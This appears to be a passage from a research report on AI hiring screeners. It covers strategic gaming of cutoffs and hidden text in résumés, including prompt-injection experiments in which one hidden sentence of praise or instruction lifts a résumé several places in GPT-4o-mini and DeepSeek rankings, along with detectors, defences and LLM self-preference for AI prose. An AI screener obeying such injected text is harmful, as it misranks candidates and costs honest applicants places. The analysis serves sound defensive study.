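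They imagine a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which improves both marks, or can cheat on the test and copy the homework. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. Study raises either mark more slowly than cheating or copying does. But to match an hour of study on both marks, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore get students to spend all their time studying by balancing the weights of the two marks correctly. If an hour of study added only 1 to each mark, cheating and copying could match it in 40 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could persuade students to study at all.

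Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that an evaluator can encourage a form of effort only if no other mix of efforts produces marks at least as good with less total effort. They also prove that if any scheme that rewards higher marks can encourage that form of effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

This suggests that an employer should combine several kinds of evidence, such as a CV, a work sample and a supervised test, that all improve with real skill but that applicants must fake separately. A screener that reads only a CV can't reward learning over embellishment if embellishment raises the same score with less effort, and a writing tool that makes embellishment easier worsens the problem.

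Real improvement doesn't remove the access gap either. Suppose each added point in the two-group example is a real point of skill, perhaps from a course that costs members of B three times as much. A cutoff of 6 would then produce no errors, because everyone it let in would be qualified by the time they applied. But it would accept 70% of A and only 50% of B. Hu and colleagues warn that such cases may be more troubling than gaming, because the inequality starts to look justified. An employer can fairly say that it needs people who can do the job. The unfairness is then that the course is harder for members of B to afford, which a better screener won't fix.

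### Randomised rules and noisy scores

A fixed cutoff encourages gaming because a small change in score can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg consider rules that instead raise the chance of acceptance gradually. Under such a rule, an applicant has no reason to add a point if the improvement in her chances isn't worth the effort or expense.

In the two-group example, the employer could reject everyone with a score below 4.5, accept everyone above 7.5, and raise the chance of acceptance by 1/3 for each point in between. Gaming the screener for an extra point then gains a member of A nothing on balance and leaves a member of B worse off, so nobody does it. The two groups have the same chances at every level of skill, which makes this lottery fairer than the best fixed cutoff. The lottery wrongly accepts some people with a skill of 5 and wrongly rejects some with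 a skill of 7, but it is still more accurate than the cutoff, since it is wrong about 7.5% of applicants instead of 10%.

This works only if the employer keeps its word. Once everyone submits an honest application, it could quietly apply a cutoff of 6 and make no mistakes. Applicants who expected this would go back to gaming. Braverman and Garg prove, for a single score and under mild assumptions about costs, that the screener has this incentive under any randomised rule more accurate than the best fixed cutoff. They also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical results, and that the right probabilities change when people apply to many institutions. An applicant who can reuse one gamed CV at twenty employers might find gaming worthwhile even if it only slightly improves her chances at each.

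Their alternative is to make the score noisy, for example by restricting what the screener is allowed to see. A fixed cutoff on a noisy score works much like a lottery, except that the employer can't remove the noise afterwards. In an example with bell-shaped distributions, they show that when gaming is easier for one of two equally qualified groups, enough noise makes decisions equally accurate for both, and sometimes more accurate overall. Without noise, the minority in their example gets less accurate decisions whether gaming is easier or harder for it, because the employer fits the cutoff to the majority. They call this a disadvantage, but if gaming is easier for the minority, the extra mistakes could well be in its favour.

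Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, object to fixed cutoffs for a different reason. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, so the difference in how two people are treated can be at most some constant times the difference between them. They prove that a fixed cutoff violates this for any constant, in both its decisions and the costs it imposes. At a cutoff of 8, a member of B with a skill of 6.99 gives up, spends nothing and is rejected, while one with a skill of 7.01 spends 0.99 and gets in. Any sharp cutoff creates a jump in outcomes because it separates people who are nearly identical, but the jump in costs is specific to gaming.

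They draw the cutoff at random from a range wide enough to smooth out both jumps. Applicants in their model respond to the cutoff after the draw, so this spreads the burden of gaming more evenly but doesn't discourage gaming. On simulated applicants based on American credit scores, the strictest version reduced the largest difference in treatment between two people, relative to how much they differed, from 4.4 to 0.1. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.587 even with the mildest version. The gaps between racial groups did not consistently shrink in either dataset, so the unequal burden of gaming still has to be addressed even when similar individuals are treated alike.

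### Where the model fits language models badly

The model assumes that applicants know the rule. With an LLM screener, even the employer may not know it, because nobody can write down exactly how the LLM turns a CV into a score. Applicants will still try to influence it, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out, and they may succeed. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring and loans. Without seeing the rule, the applicants asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 where to direct their effort. In most settings, their scores rose on average about as much as those of perfectly informed applicants, and sometimes more. This suggests that a secret rule protects a screener less than one might expect when applicants can ask a chatbot, although the simulated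 applicants followed the advice exactly and the features were items such as education and debt, not free text. How much secrecy matters can be studied with models in which people know only part of the rule.

The model also assumes that people respond predictably, so the employer knows how far to raise the cutoff. In a user study, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found that people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They also show that clumsy gaming can be worse for the employer than skilful gaming, if qualified people fall just short of the cutoff while unqualified people overshoot it. Tactics also spread from person to person. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's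 recommendations. In that case, how hard it is for a person to game the system depends on whom she knows, and it can suddenly become much easier. An LLM screener adds more uncertainty, because it may give the same CV different scores on different occasions, as Privacy International found with Talenteria.

The model's most important assumption is that gaming has a cost, because the cutoff works only if that cost deters unqualified people from reaching it. Suppose that a new tool reduces group A's cost from 1/3 to 1/10 per point, while group B's cost stays at 1. Everyone in A can then add 10 points and reach any cutoff on the scale, so their scores no longer indicate their skill. Raising the cutoff excludes no unqualified members of A but still rejects qualified members of B. The employer's best choice is to return the cutoff to 7 and accept all of A, 60% of whom are unqualified. Randomizing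 acceptance doesn't solve the problem either, because each extra point can raise the chance of acceptance by no more than the cost of that point. As that cost approaches zero, the rule becomes a lottery in which scores have no effect.

AI writing tools have brought many applicants close to this situation. Once learned, a tactic takes almost no effort to repeat, but applicants who have never heard of it can't use it. The main remaining deterrent is the risk of being caught, which depends on the employer. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) presents a model in which a screener's attempts to curb gaming change how difficult or risky it is for later applicants, in ways the screener can't fully predict. Better detection of hidden text would increase the risk for applicants who lie but not for those who don't, which a higher cutoff can't do.

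## Hidden text in résumés: who uses it and whether it works

The harm hidden text does to other applicants depends on how many people use it and how far it moves them up the ranking. There is fairly good evidence on how many people use it, but much less on how well it works.

### What hireEZ found in its files

The best count of hidden text in résumés comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched two collections from the recruitment company hireEZ after it had removed names and contact details. The first holds 83,277 résumés, dated July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The second holds 113,405 résumés, dated July 2019 to December 2025, from the databases in which employers store applications. The researchers' detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the first collection and 0.91% in the second.

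The detector first uses a program to check whether a person looking at the page could see each piece of text in the file. About 2% of résumés fail this check. An LLM then reads only the flagged passages and judges whether somebody put them there to influence a screener or they got there by accident. The researchers checked this detector against a slower one they also built, which gives a model pictures of the pages alongside the extracted text and asks what is missing from the pictures.

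Most of the hidden text they found was inserted content, mainly lists of skills. It made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 95.7% in the longer one. That leaves about 140 résumés with inserted instructions, or one in 1,400. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's announcement of the study, Kingery (2026) wrote that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions, which is more than ten times the share the study found.

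It is also doubtful that Zhang and colleagues' figure is a conservative lower bound, as they call it. Their detector misses some cases, but it also flags some résumés that contain no deliberate hidden text. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the newer résumés. The first flagged 793, and after checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that about 683 of these contained deliberate hidden text. The second detector found 41 more, bringing the total to about 724, which is fewer than the 793 the first detector flagged.

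The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. But a sample of 100 can't rule out that both detectors missed hidden text in as many as 3% of résumés. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be a little lower or much higher.

### A rise in 2024, then a fall

In the longer collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate also fell in the newer collection, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

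According to the study's abstract, hidden text "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". This is true of 2024 compared with the years before it, but by the end of 2025 the rate in the longer collection had fallen back to its level before the increase.

Kingery reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The rate fell, so the rise mostly reflects growth in the number of résumés hireEZ handled. If the rate fell by a third, that total must have grown about tenfold. Employers still have more files to deal with, but the rise doesn't show that applicants became more willing to hide text, and a given rival is no more likely to have done so.

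Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. Tianlong Chen, a co-author and hireEZ's former chief AI scientist, told Kingery about lessons on TikTok and YouTube and free templates. Yet the recruiters and applicants in The Star's article thought inserted instructions rose sharply in 2025, when hireEZ's overall rate was falling. The data don't show why these accounts differ. Recruiters may have only just started to look, or instructions may have spread while hidden skills became less common, since instructions make up 9.5% of cases in the newer collection but 4.3% in the longer one.

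### Which applicants hide text

The differences between groups are small. The table shows the share of résumés the detector flagged, with the count in brackets where Zhang and colleagues state it.

| Group | Newer collection | Longer collection |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 1.19% (993) | 0.91% (1,037) |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% | 1.14% |
| Doctorate | 0.56% (7) | 0.57% (5) |
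| Technology, information and media | about 1.26% (279) | about 1.04% (180) |

The gap between master's and bachelor's degrees is about 0.2 percentage points in both collections, which is little more than the detector's error. About one in seven flagged résumés was flagged wrongly, which accounts for nearly 0.2 percentage points of the overall rate. Much of the gap could arise if people with master's degrees more often used a résumé design that confuses the detector.

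The low rate for doctorates is based on only twelve flagged résumés. At the overall rates, the detector would have flagged about 23, so the shortfall may well be real, but a few more or fewer cases would change the rate noticeably.

Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates in both collections, and managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest as an explanation that competition is fierce at the start of a career and the stakes are high near the top. In the newer collection, people with 15 to 20 years of experience had the highest rate of any experience group, at 1.40% (48 flagged résumés), while the rate for people with more than 20 years was about 0.8%. In the longer collection, rates hardly varied with experience.

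The rate in the newer collection was 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America. Africa, Oceania and South America had too few cases to report.

Engineers and IT workers had the most flagged résumés of any job function, with 119 and 83 in the newer collection and 77 and 56 in the longer one. These counts are high because so many of them apply, and their rates are close to average. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both collections. Media and the arts had the highest rates, but their samples were too small to be reliable.

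People with doctorates and IT workers don't stand out as users of hidden text, which is weak evidence against a large gap in access by education or technical skill. The study has no data on race, sex or income. Income matters most here because the worry is that people who can pay for coaching learn tactics that others never hear of.

How often a group uses a tactic is also a poor measure of how many of its members know about it. Suppose 10% of one group know how to hide text and a tenth of those do it, while 2% of another group know how and half of those do it. Both groups would have a usage rate of 1%, although the knowledge is five times as common in the first. Those who know how in the second group might be more willing to do it because they are more desperate for work, or because they do not realise that recruiters can find the text.

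### Why estimates run from 1% to 41%

Other figures are far higher than hireEZ's. In The Star's article, ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, reports detecting hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52% of the others said they were considering it. But Greenhouse estimates that only 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

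ManpowerGroup's 10% figure counts hidden text, some of which may be accidental. At hireEZ, about 2% of résumés were flagged for text that looked hidden, and the LLM dismissed roughly half of those flags. Different definitions could therefore explain a gap between 1% and 2%, but not between 1% and 10%. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants, or it may use AI on the kinds of application where hidden text is most common.

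Greenhouse's 41% is a share of people, while the other figures are shares of résumés. Someone who hid text in only one of forty résumés would count fully in the survey, but only one in forty of their résumés would add to employers' totals. If everyone in the 41% did this, about 1% of résumés would contain hidden text, and the two Greenhouse figures would match. But people can easily send the same file again, so they would probably use it more than once. The graduate in The Star's article sent hers to about 30 employers.

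More likely, the survey figure is too high. The survey was about "prompt injections", security researchers' term for text that steers a model away from its task. Nearly three-quarters of respondents used AI themselves, and some may have thought the term meant typing a prompt into ChatGPT for help with a résumé.

Respondents in some occupations may also be more willing to say they have used the tactic. Paoli (2025), in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*, reports that the survey figure was highest in IT, at 65%, followed by banking and finance, at 54%. In hireEZ's files, however, IT workers are close to average.

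Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the higher figure, because it sells products for the identity checks and better "hiring signals" that its announcement recommends. But hireEZ has a similar interest, because it has built both detectors into its own systems, and its figure is about 1%. Greenhouse's survey of hiring managers also fits a low rate. Only 22% said they had caught hidden prompts in résumés, which would be surprising if two in five applicants were sending them, although many managers may never look.

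Even a 1% rate can matter a lot when places are scarce. The company in the ICO's report that gets 10,000 applications for 100 places would receive about 100 résumés with hidden text. If the tactic worked for only a tenth of those applicants, ten people who hid nothing would lose a place.

### How far a single sentence can move a résumé

Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether hidden text worked on live systems, and their data contain no hiring decisions. The Star's article describes mixed results. The graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé, then six from about 30 after she inserted instructions. That's a big difference for luck alone, but she may have applied for different jobs or at a better time of year, and people for whom the tactic failed have less reason to tell their stories. Fame Razak received five interview invitations within days,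 and at least one rejection from a recruiter who found the text. A British recruiter noticed Tom Oliver's hidden text, and he didn't get the job.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* reports a controlled test. The researchers wrote ten artificial résumés for an IT support post that asked for at least five years' experience, and had a model rank them. They then added one sentence to a résumé and had the model rank all ten again. The sentence either praised the candidate or gave the model an instruction. Neither version mentioned any new skill or qualification, so a valid screener would have ignored both.

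In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The researchers ran each test 100 times, in random order, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the average number of places gained, followed by how often the résumé rose at all.

| Model and candidate | With praise | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, equal candidates | 4.16 places, 86.2% | 4.09 places, 85.4% |
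| GPT-4o-mini, equal candidates | 0.64 places, 7.4% | 2.36 places, 59.7% |
| DeepSeek, stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.46 places, 59.2% | 1.96 places, 79.0% |
| DeepSeek, weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.04 places, 41.0% | 6.50 places, 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 0.11 places, 13.6% | 1.03 places, 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, weaker candidate in a mixed pool | −0.04 places, 6.8% | 2.64 places, 45.6% |

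In DeepSeek's rankings of ten résumés, one sentence of praise raised a résumé by an average of 4.16 places. The largest possible average gain is 4.5, because the average starting place is 5.5. Praise had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, but an instruction often worked.

The mixed pool matters more for fairness because hidden text can lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one there. The researchers write that stronger candidates "retain higher success rates" with DeepSeek. This holds for hidden praise, but with a hidden instruction, weaker candidates rose 93.2% of the time and stronger candidates 79.0%. Part of that gap is an artefact, because a candidate who is already first can't rise. If a stronger candidate always started in first place, the stronger group could succeed at most 80% of the time, so 79.0% would be close to the maximum.

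If DeepSeek ranked purely by experience, the five weaker candidates would start in sixth to tenth place, or eighth on average. A gain of 6.5 places would take such a candidate to first or second, past rivals with twice the experience. The paper's summary that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones understates this case. Its finding that differences in quality make the tactic less effective on average holds for both models with praise and for GPT-4o-mini with an instruction, but not for DeepSeek with an instruction, where the average gain was 4.2 places in the mixed pool and 4.1 among equals.

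These numbers show how large the effect can be, but they don't measure it at a typical employer. The experiment covers one job, one résumé template and pools of ten. GPT-4o-mini is old, and employers may use newer models that behave differently. The models also received each résumé whole, as plain text, whereas software that sorts résumés into fields might discard the added sentence. The weaker candidates met the job's minimum requirement, so the experiment doesn't show that the sentence can get an unqualified person through. Years of experience are a crude measure of merit, but there is no dispute about which candidate had more.

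### When most applicants do it

The researchers also added the text to several résumés at once. With DeepSeek, in the pool of equal candidates, the gains from both kinds of text shrank steadily as more résumés contained it, and were close to zero once about 80% did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with instructions, but praise had hardly affected it to begin with.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. There are only ten ranks, so if all ten candidates manipulate their résumés, their average gain must be zero. If a model put every manipulator ahead of every honest candidate, one manipulator among ten equally qualified candidates would gain 4.5 places on average, five would gain 2.5 each and eight would gain one each. The gains in the experiment seem to have fallen faster, which suggests that DeepSeek largely returned to its original order when nearly every résumé contained the same sentence.

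The tactic therefore helps applicants most while few people know it. At a rate of 1%, applicants who hide text usually have little competition from others doing the same. Like Boston's sophisticated parents, who gained nothing by teaching other families to strategise, they have nothing to gain by sharing the tactic. They would even lose by sharing it, because each new user makes it less useful to the rest.

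The unfairness would not necessarily disappear if more people learned the tactic. Any places that manipulators gain come from honest candidates. If eight manipulators gain an average of a quarter of a place each, the two remaining honest candidates lose one place each. As the honest group shrinks, even a small average gain for manipulators can mean a serious loss for each honest candidate. Those left in that group would be people who had not heard of the tactic, thought it wrong or couldn't risk being caught.

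If hidden text became common, hidden skills would also affect screening differently from hidden praise. A model can still rank candidates by experience when all their résumés contain the same compliment, but it loses the information it needs to tell them apart when every résumé contains every skill in the advert. The ranking experiment tested only the case of identical praise.

### Hidden skills and keywords

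This gap in the evidence matters because most of what applicants actually hide is inserted content. Zhang and colleagues think applicants prefer it because it works on more kinds of screener, including those that only match keywords. Their explanation is sensible, but the tactic's popularity doesn't prove that it works, because applicants rarely find out why they got an interview.

Existing tests have produced conflicting results. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes an experiment on public chatbots with two résumés for a post as finance director. Both came from someone who had worked only in the service industry, but one was full of finance terms that made no sense in context. For example, it mentioned overhearing other people talk about working capital. The terms were visible, but a model that reads only extracted text would process hidden terms the same way.

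One version of Grok scored the ordinary résumé at 15 out of 100 and the one with finance terms at 92. A version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, scored them at 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés uniformly low scores, and ChatGPT described the second as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience. The test had only three runs per résumé, but a difference of nearly 80 points is too large to attribute to chance.

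Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested several kinds of hidden text on a range of models. Hidden keywords worked least often on most models. This is mildly reassuring about LLM screeners, but not about older software that only counts matching words.

Applicants usually can't know which model an employer uses, so whether hidden text helps them is partly luck. The same hidden skills may put an applicant at the top with one employer's screener and have no effect with another's. This doesn't make the tactic any fairer to honest applicants, who gain nothing from it and fall in the ranking when it works for someone else.

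### Protecting the screener

Employers can do a lot to stop AI screening systems from following instructions inserted in résumés. In their November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues reduced compliance with such instructions from about 96% to below 6% by separating the applicant's text more clearly from the employer's instructions. The results varied by model, and one model kept following the inserted instructions under one of the protections, so an employer has to test the system it uses.

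A false list of skills can still mislead a model that ignores hidden instructions, because the list contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were known to contain hidden text. Two of the detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the cases, because they look for suspicious commands. The third caught 87%, but it flagged almost every résumé, and fewer than one in a hundred of those it flagged contained hidden text.

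Defences can also hurt applicants who have hidden nothing. In tests by Mu and colleagues, defences lowered the screener's acceptance rate for honest applicants from 46.2% to between 26.8% and 35.9%. An honest applicant could therefore lose a place to a manipulator at a company without defences, or be rejected because of the defences at a company that has them.

### Who gets wrongly accused

Zhang and colleagues' résumé detector is much better than the general ones, but it still flags some innocent applicants. Its precision was 86.1%, so about 110 of the 793 résumés it flagged in the comparison with the second detector contained no deliberate hidden text. The causes of these false positives included decorative text, leftovers from document-conversion software, and unusual headers and footers.

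That is about one wrong accusation per 560 résumés. Greenhouse's platform handles some 300 million applications a year, so a detector with the same error rate would wrongly flag about half a million of them.

The real number of innocent applicants is probably higher than 110 in 793, because the researchers judged intent from the files alone. They counted a case as deliberate if the text was hard to see and looked like an attempt to influence a screener. Chen told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. The researchers would have counted such a file as deliberate, although the applicant had done nothing dishonest.

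Such applicants may also be the ones with the least help. Someone who pays a professional to prepare a résumé is less likely to send a free template, and someone with technical knowledge is more likely to notice that a file contains extra text. Nobody has measured this, since the study doesn't break down false accusations by group. If it is true, strict enforcement would further disadvantage applicants without that help. They would lose places to people who hide text on purpose, and lose more when they are wrongly suspected of doing it themselves.

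An employer can cheaply avoid most of the first detector's errors by running the second detector on the résumés the first has flagged, and acting only when both agree. The second detector costs over a hundred times as much per résumé, but running it on the 793 flagged résumés would cost only about $11. Both detectors flagged 517 of these, and the researchers found deliberate hidden text in all 100 that they checked. The 110 or so mistakes were all among the 276 that only the first detector had flagged. Requiring both detectors to agree still wouldn't protect the person with the bad template, and it would miss about 200 of the 724 or so known cases. Missing those cases seems acceptable if the penalty is rejection.

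Penalties vary by recruiter. Natalie Park, the recruiter in The Star's article who rejects everyone she catches, wants candidates who present themselves honestly. Louis Taylor, who found Oliver's hidden text, telephoned him about it. Taylor said that some managers see the tactic as original thinking and others as deceit. The same file can therefore help or end an application, depending on who opens it. Applicants who are rejected automatically, without a call like Taylor's, get no chance to explain where the text came from and may never learn why they were rejected.

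A gentler option is to delete any text a human reader couldn't see and score the rest. The employer then doesn't have to judge the applicant's intent, and a mistake does little harm to an innocent applicant, since losing a stray watermark shouldn't change a score. But this removes the main deterrent, because an applicant who loses nothing by hiding text has good reason to try again with the next employer, whose screener may not catch it.

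## When the applicant's writing tool suits the screener

Even with hidden text deleted, the visible text can give an applicant an advantage. If a screener rates one AI model's prose above another's, or above what people write themselves, her chances depend partly on her writing tool. She has deceived nobody and may never learn that the tool helped her.

### Models that judge their own summaries

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that jobseekers had written on the site LiveCareer before generative AI became common. They removed the summary from each résumé and had each of nine models write a new one of 30 to 80 words from what remained. Each model then acted as the screener and chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the one the person had written. The researchers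 randomised the order because models can favour whichever text comes first.

Self-preference is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points.

AI models often write better than jobseekers do, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They first used a regression to adjust for differences in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Six of the nine models still favoured their own text by 67 to 82 percentage points. The other three, all small, had much weaker preferences or none. GPT-4o had the largest gap, so it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9% of the time. Pagan and colleagues cite this result as models favouring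 their own résumés 67–82% of the time, but those figures are the gaps between the two rates. The models would pick their own text 83–91% of the time.

For the second control, the researchers paid 18 people from the site Prolific to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this test picked their own summaries even where the annotators preferred the human ones. But each comparison had only three annotators, who judged 30 pairs each. The exact figures also vary between versions of the analysis, and in an earlier conference abstract Xu and colleagues put the range at 68% to 92%.

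### Better facts, or a taste for AI prose?

The regression can't fully separate style from content, because the models wrote from the whole résumé while the screener saw only the summaries. In one example, a jobseeker's own summary asks for work in customer service and mentions a friendly attitude. GPT-4o's summary of the same person includes a degree, a second language and jobs as a teacher and a nursing aide. A careful recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well choose GPT-4o's.

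Xu and colleagues also ran a test in which the models polished the person's own summary and were told not to add or remove facts. By the paper's formula, the same six models favoured their own versions by 47 to 69 points. GPT-4o's figure dropped from 82 to 49. Added facts may explain a good part of the first result for some models, but a large preference for the polished wording remains. The polishing test is also closer to real screening, since a screener usually reads the whole résumé and would find any facts the summary left out.

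It is less clear that each model prefers its own text in particular. Xu and colleagues never had a model choose between a human summary and one by a different AI model, so GPT-4o might have chosen any AI summary just as often.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of comparison can matter. It studied AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising news. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right. So the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one, and counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own. When they reran four earlier studies this way, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That figure doesn't carry over to résumés, where there is seldom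 a right answer, but a résumé study needs the same kind of comparison.

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared AI models directly with each other. With controls for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 15.5. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by about 18 points, and LLaMA had no clear preference. When the researchers used the annotators' judgments to measure quality, they found no significant self-preference between models. The apparent self-preference against human writers therefore seems to be mostly a preference for AI prose, with some real self-preference in particular models.

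### The simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, 30 times each. In every run, they drew five people and pooled two summaries of each, the person's own and one by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten. With no preference for either kind, it would choose two AI summaries on average.

On average across three screening models, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the motor trade. If the 60% is a relative increase, as the wording implies, AI summaries filled about 2.5 of the 4 places. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and a 60-point gap would mean they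 filled 3.5.

Nobody in the simulated applicant pool used a different AI model from the employer's, so the simulation can't measure how much an applicant gains from using the same one. The screener was also given no job description and no work history beyond the summary, so it probably relied more on the writing than an employer's system would.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies that an employer could apply without retraining a model. In the first, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small LLaMA models and went by majority vote. The table shows self-preference against human text, in percentage points, after the quality controls.

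| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well on only one of the three models. The vote looks more effective, though part of its success may come from adding noise. One of the small models had no preference for its own text and the other had a weak one, perhaps because they could hardly tell the summaries apart. Two extra voters choosing at random would overrule the main screener a quarter of the time and halve its self-preference, which would take GPT-4o from 82 to 41. The paper doesn't report whether the panel still picked the better candidates. An employer should check this before adopting the vote, because a screener that chose at random would also have no self-preference.

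### Eleven writing tools, nine screeners

Pagan and colleagues studied a market in which every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, they took fifty candidates, half of them strong matches and half moderate, and had each of eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of these models also acted as screeners, scoring each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on each letter alone, and on the CV and letter together. They ran each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000.

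Their preference gap shows how much a screener favours a particular writing tool:

gap(screener, tool) = average score for that tool's letters − average score for all eleven tools' letters

All eleven tools wrote for the same candidates, so differences in candidates' quality cancel out. A gap of +0.45 means a tool's letters score 0.45 points above the screener's average.

When the screeners saw only the letter, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap across the nine screeners, at +0.45, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at +0.44. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two small models that run on a laptop, had the lowest, at −0.53. The difference between the highest and lowest is 0.98 points, about half the average difference between strong and moderate candidates (1.89 points).

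When screeners also saw the CV, the choice of tool mattered much less. The highest gap fell to +0.12, while strong candidates scored 2.12 points above moderate ones. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.12 to +0.12 and tied for first place, while GPT-4o-mini fell to −0.05. The two laptop models stayed at the bottom. Some screeners still showed self-preference. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 above average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

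Small gaps still matter near a cutoff. The researchers gave each screener's top 25 candidates by CV letters written by one tool, and gave the other 25 candidates letters written by another. Even when both groups had the same tool, about 2 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because the letters and chance variation changed the ranking. The worst pairing gave strong candidates Llama-3.1-8B and the others DeepSeek V3.2, and 1.8 more strong candidates lost their places. With the most sensitive screener, the largest increase was 3.2.

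Real applicant pools would mix good and bad tools in both groups, so the typical number is probably lower. The test also passes half of all applicants, but many employers pass far fewer, and nobody has measured how a stricter cutoff changes the effect.

Employers can reduce the problem by choosing a screener that is more neutral between writing tools, but they have to test it with the documents they will use. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least neutral screener when given only letters and the most neutral when also given CVs. Adding CVs made DeepSeek V3.2 less neutral, leaving it the least neutral of the nine.

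### What the screeners reward

The preferences come mostly from ordinary features of the writing, above all how close the letter is to the job advert. When screeners saw only the letter, one that was a standard deviation closer to the advert scored about 0.83 points higher, with other measured features held equal. Readability came next, at 0.30 points.

This accounts for much of the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's letters matched the advert most closely. The laptop model DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest letters, averaging 288 words instead of the requested 350 to 400, and all nine screeners favoured longer letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the least readable letters, but its long words partly made up for this because the screeners favoured those too.

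GPT-4o-mini's success had little to do with self-preference. As a screener, it gave less weight to closeness to the advert than any of the other eight, which scored its letters highly for that quality. The researchers also found that a tool's identity predicted almost nothing about scores beyond what the measured features explained. With the CV in view, a statistical model that used the writing features explained 91.0% of the variation in scores, and one that used the tool's identity explained 91.1%.

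The writing tools' use of the advert bears directly on merit, because all eleven drew on it more, relative to the CV, when the candidate was a weaker match. A tool with little relevant experience to describe can still repeat what the employer wants, and a screener given only the letter rewards this. When the CV was available, the screeners rewarded closeness to it as much as closeness to the advert. An employer who scores letters separately from CVs therefore makes the letter more important and easier to inflate.

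### How the two studies fit together

The first study found preferences of up to 82 points out of 100, and the second found gaps of about a tenth of a point out of 10. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Xu and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | AI text against human text | AI text against other AI text |
| Document | Résumé summary alone | Cover letter, with and without the CV |
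| Screener's task | Pick one of two | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Main result | Most models strongly prefer their own text to a person's | Modest differences between tools, smaller with the CV |

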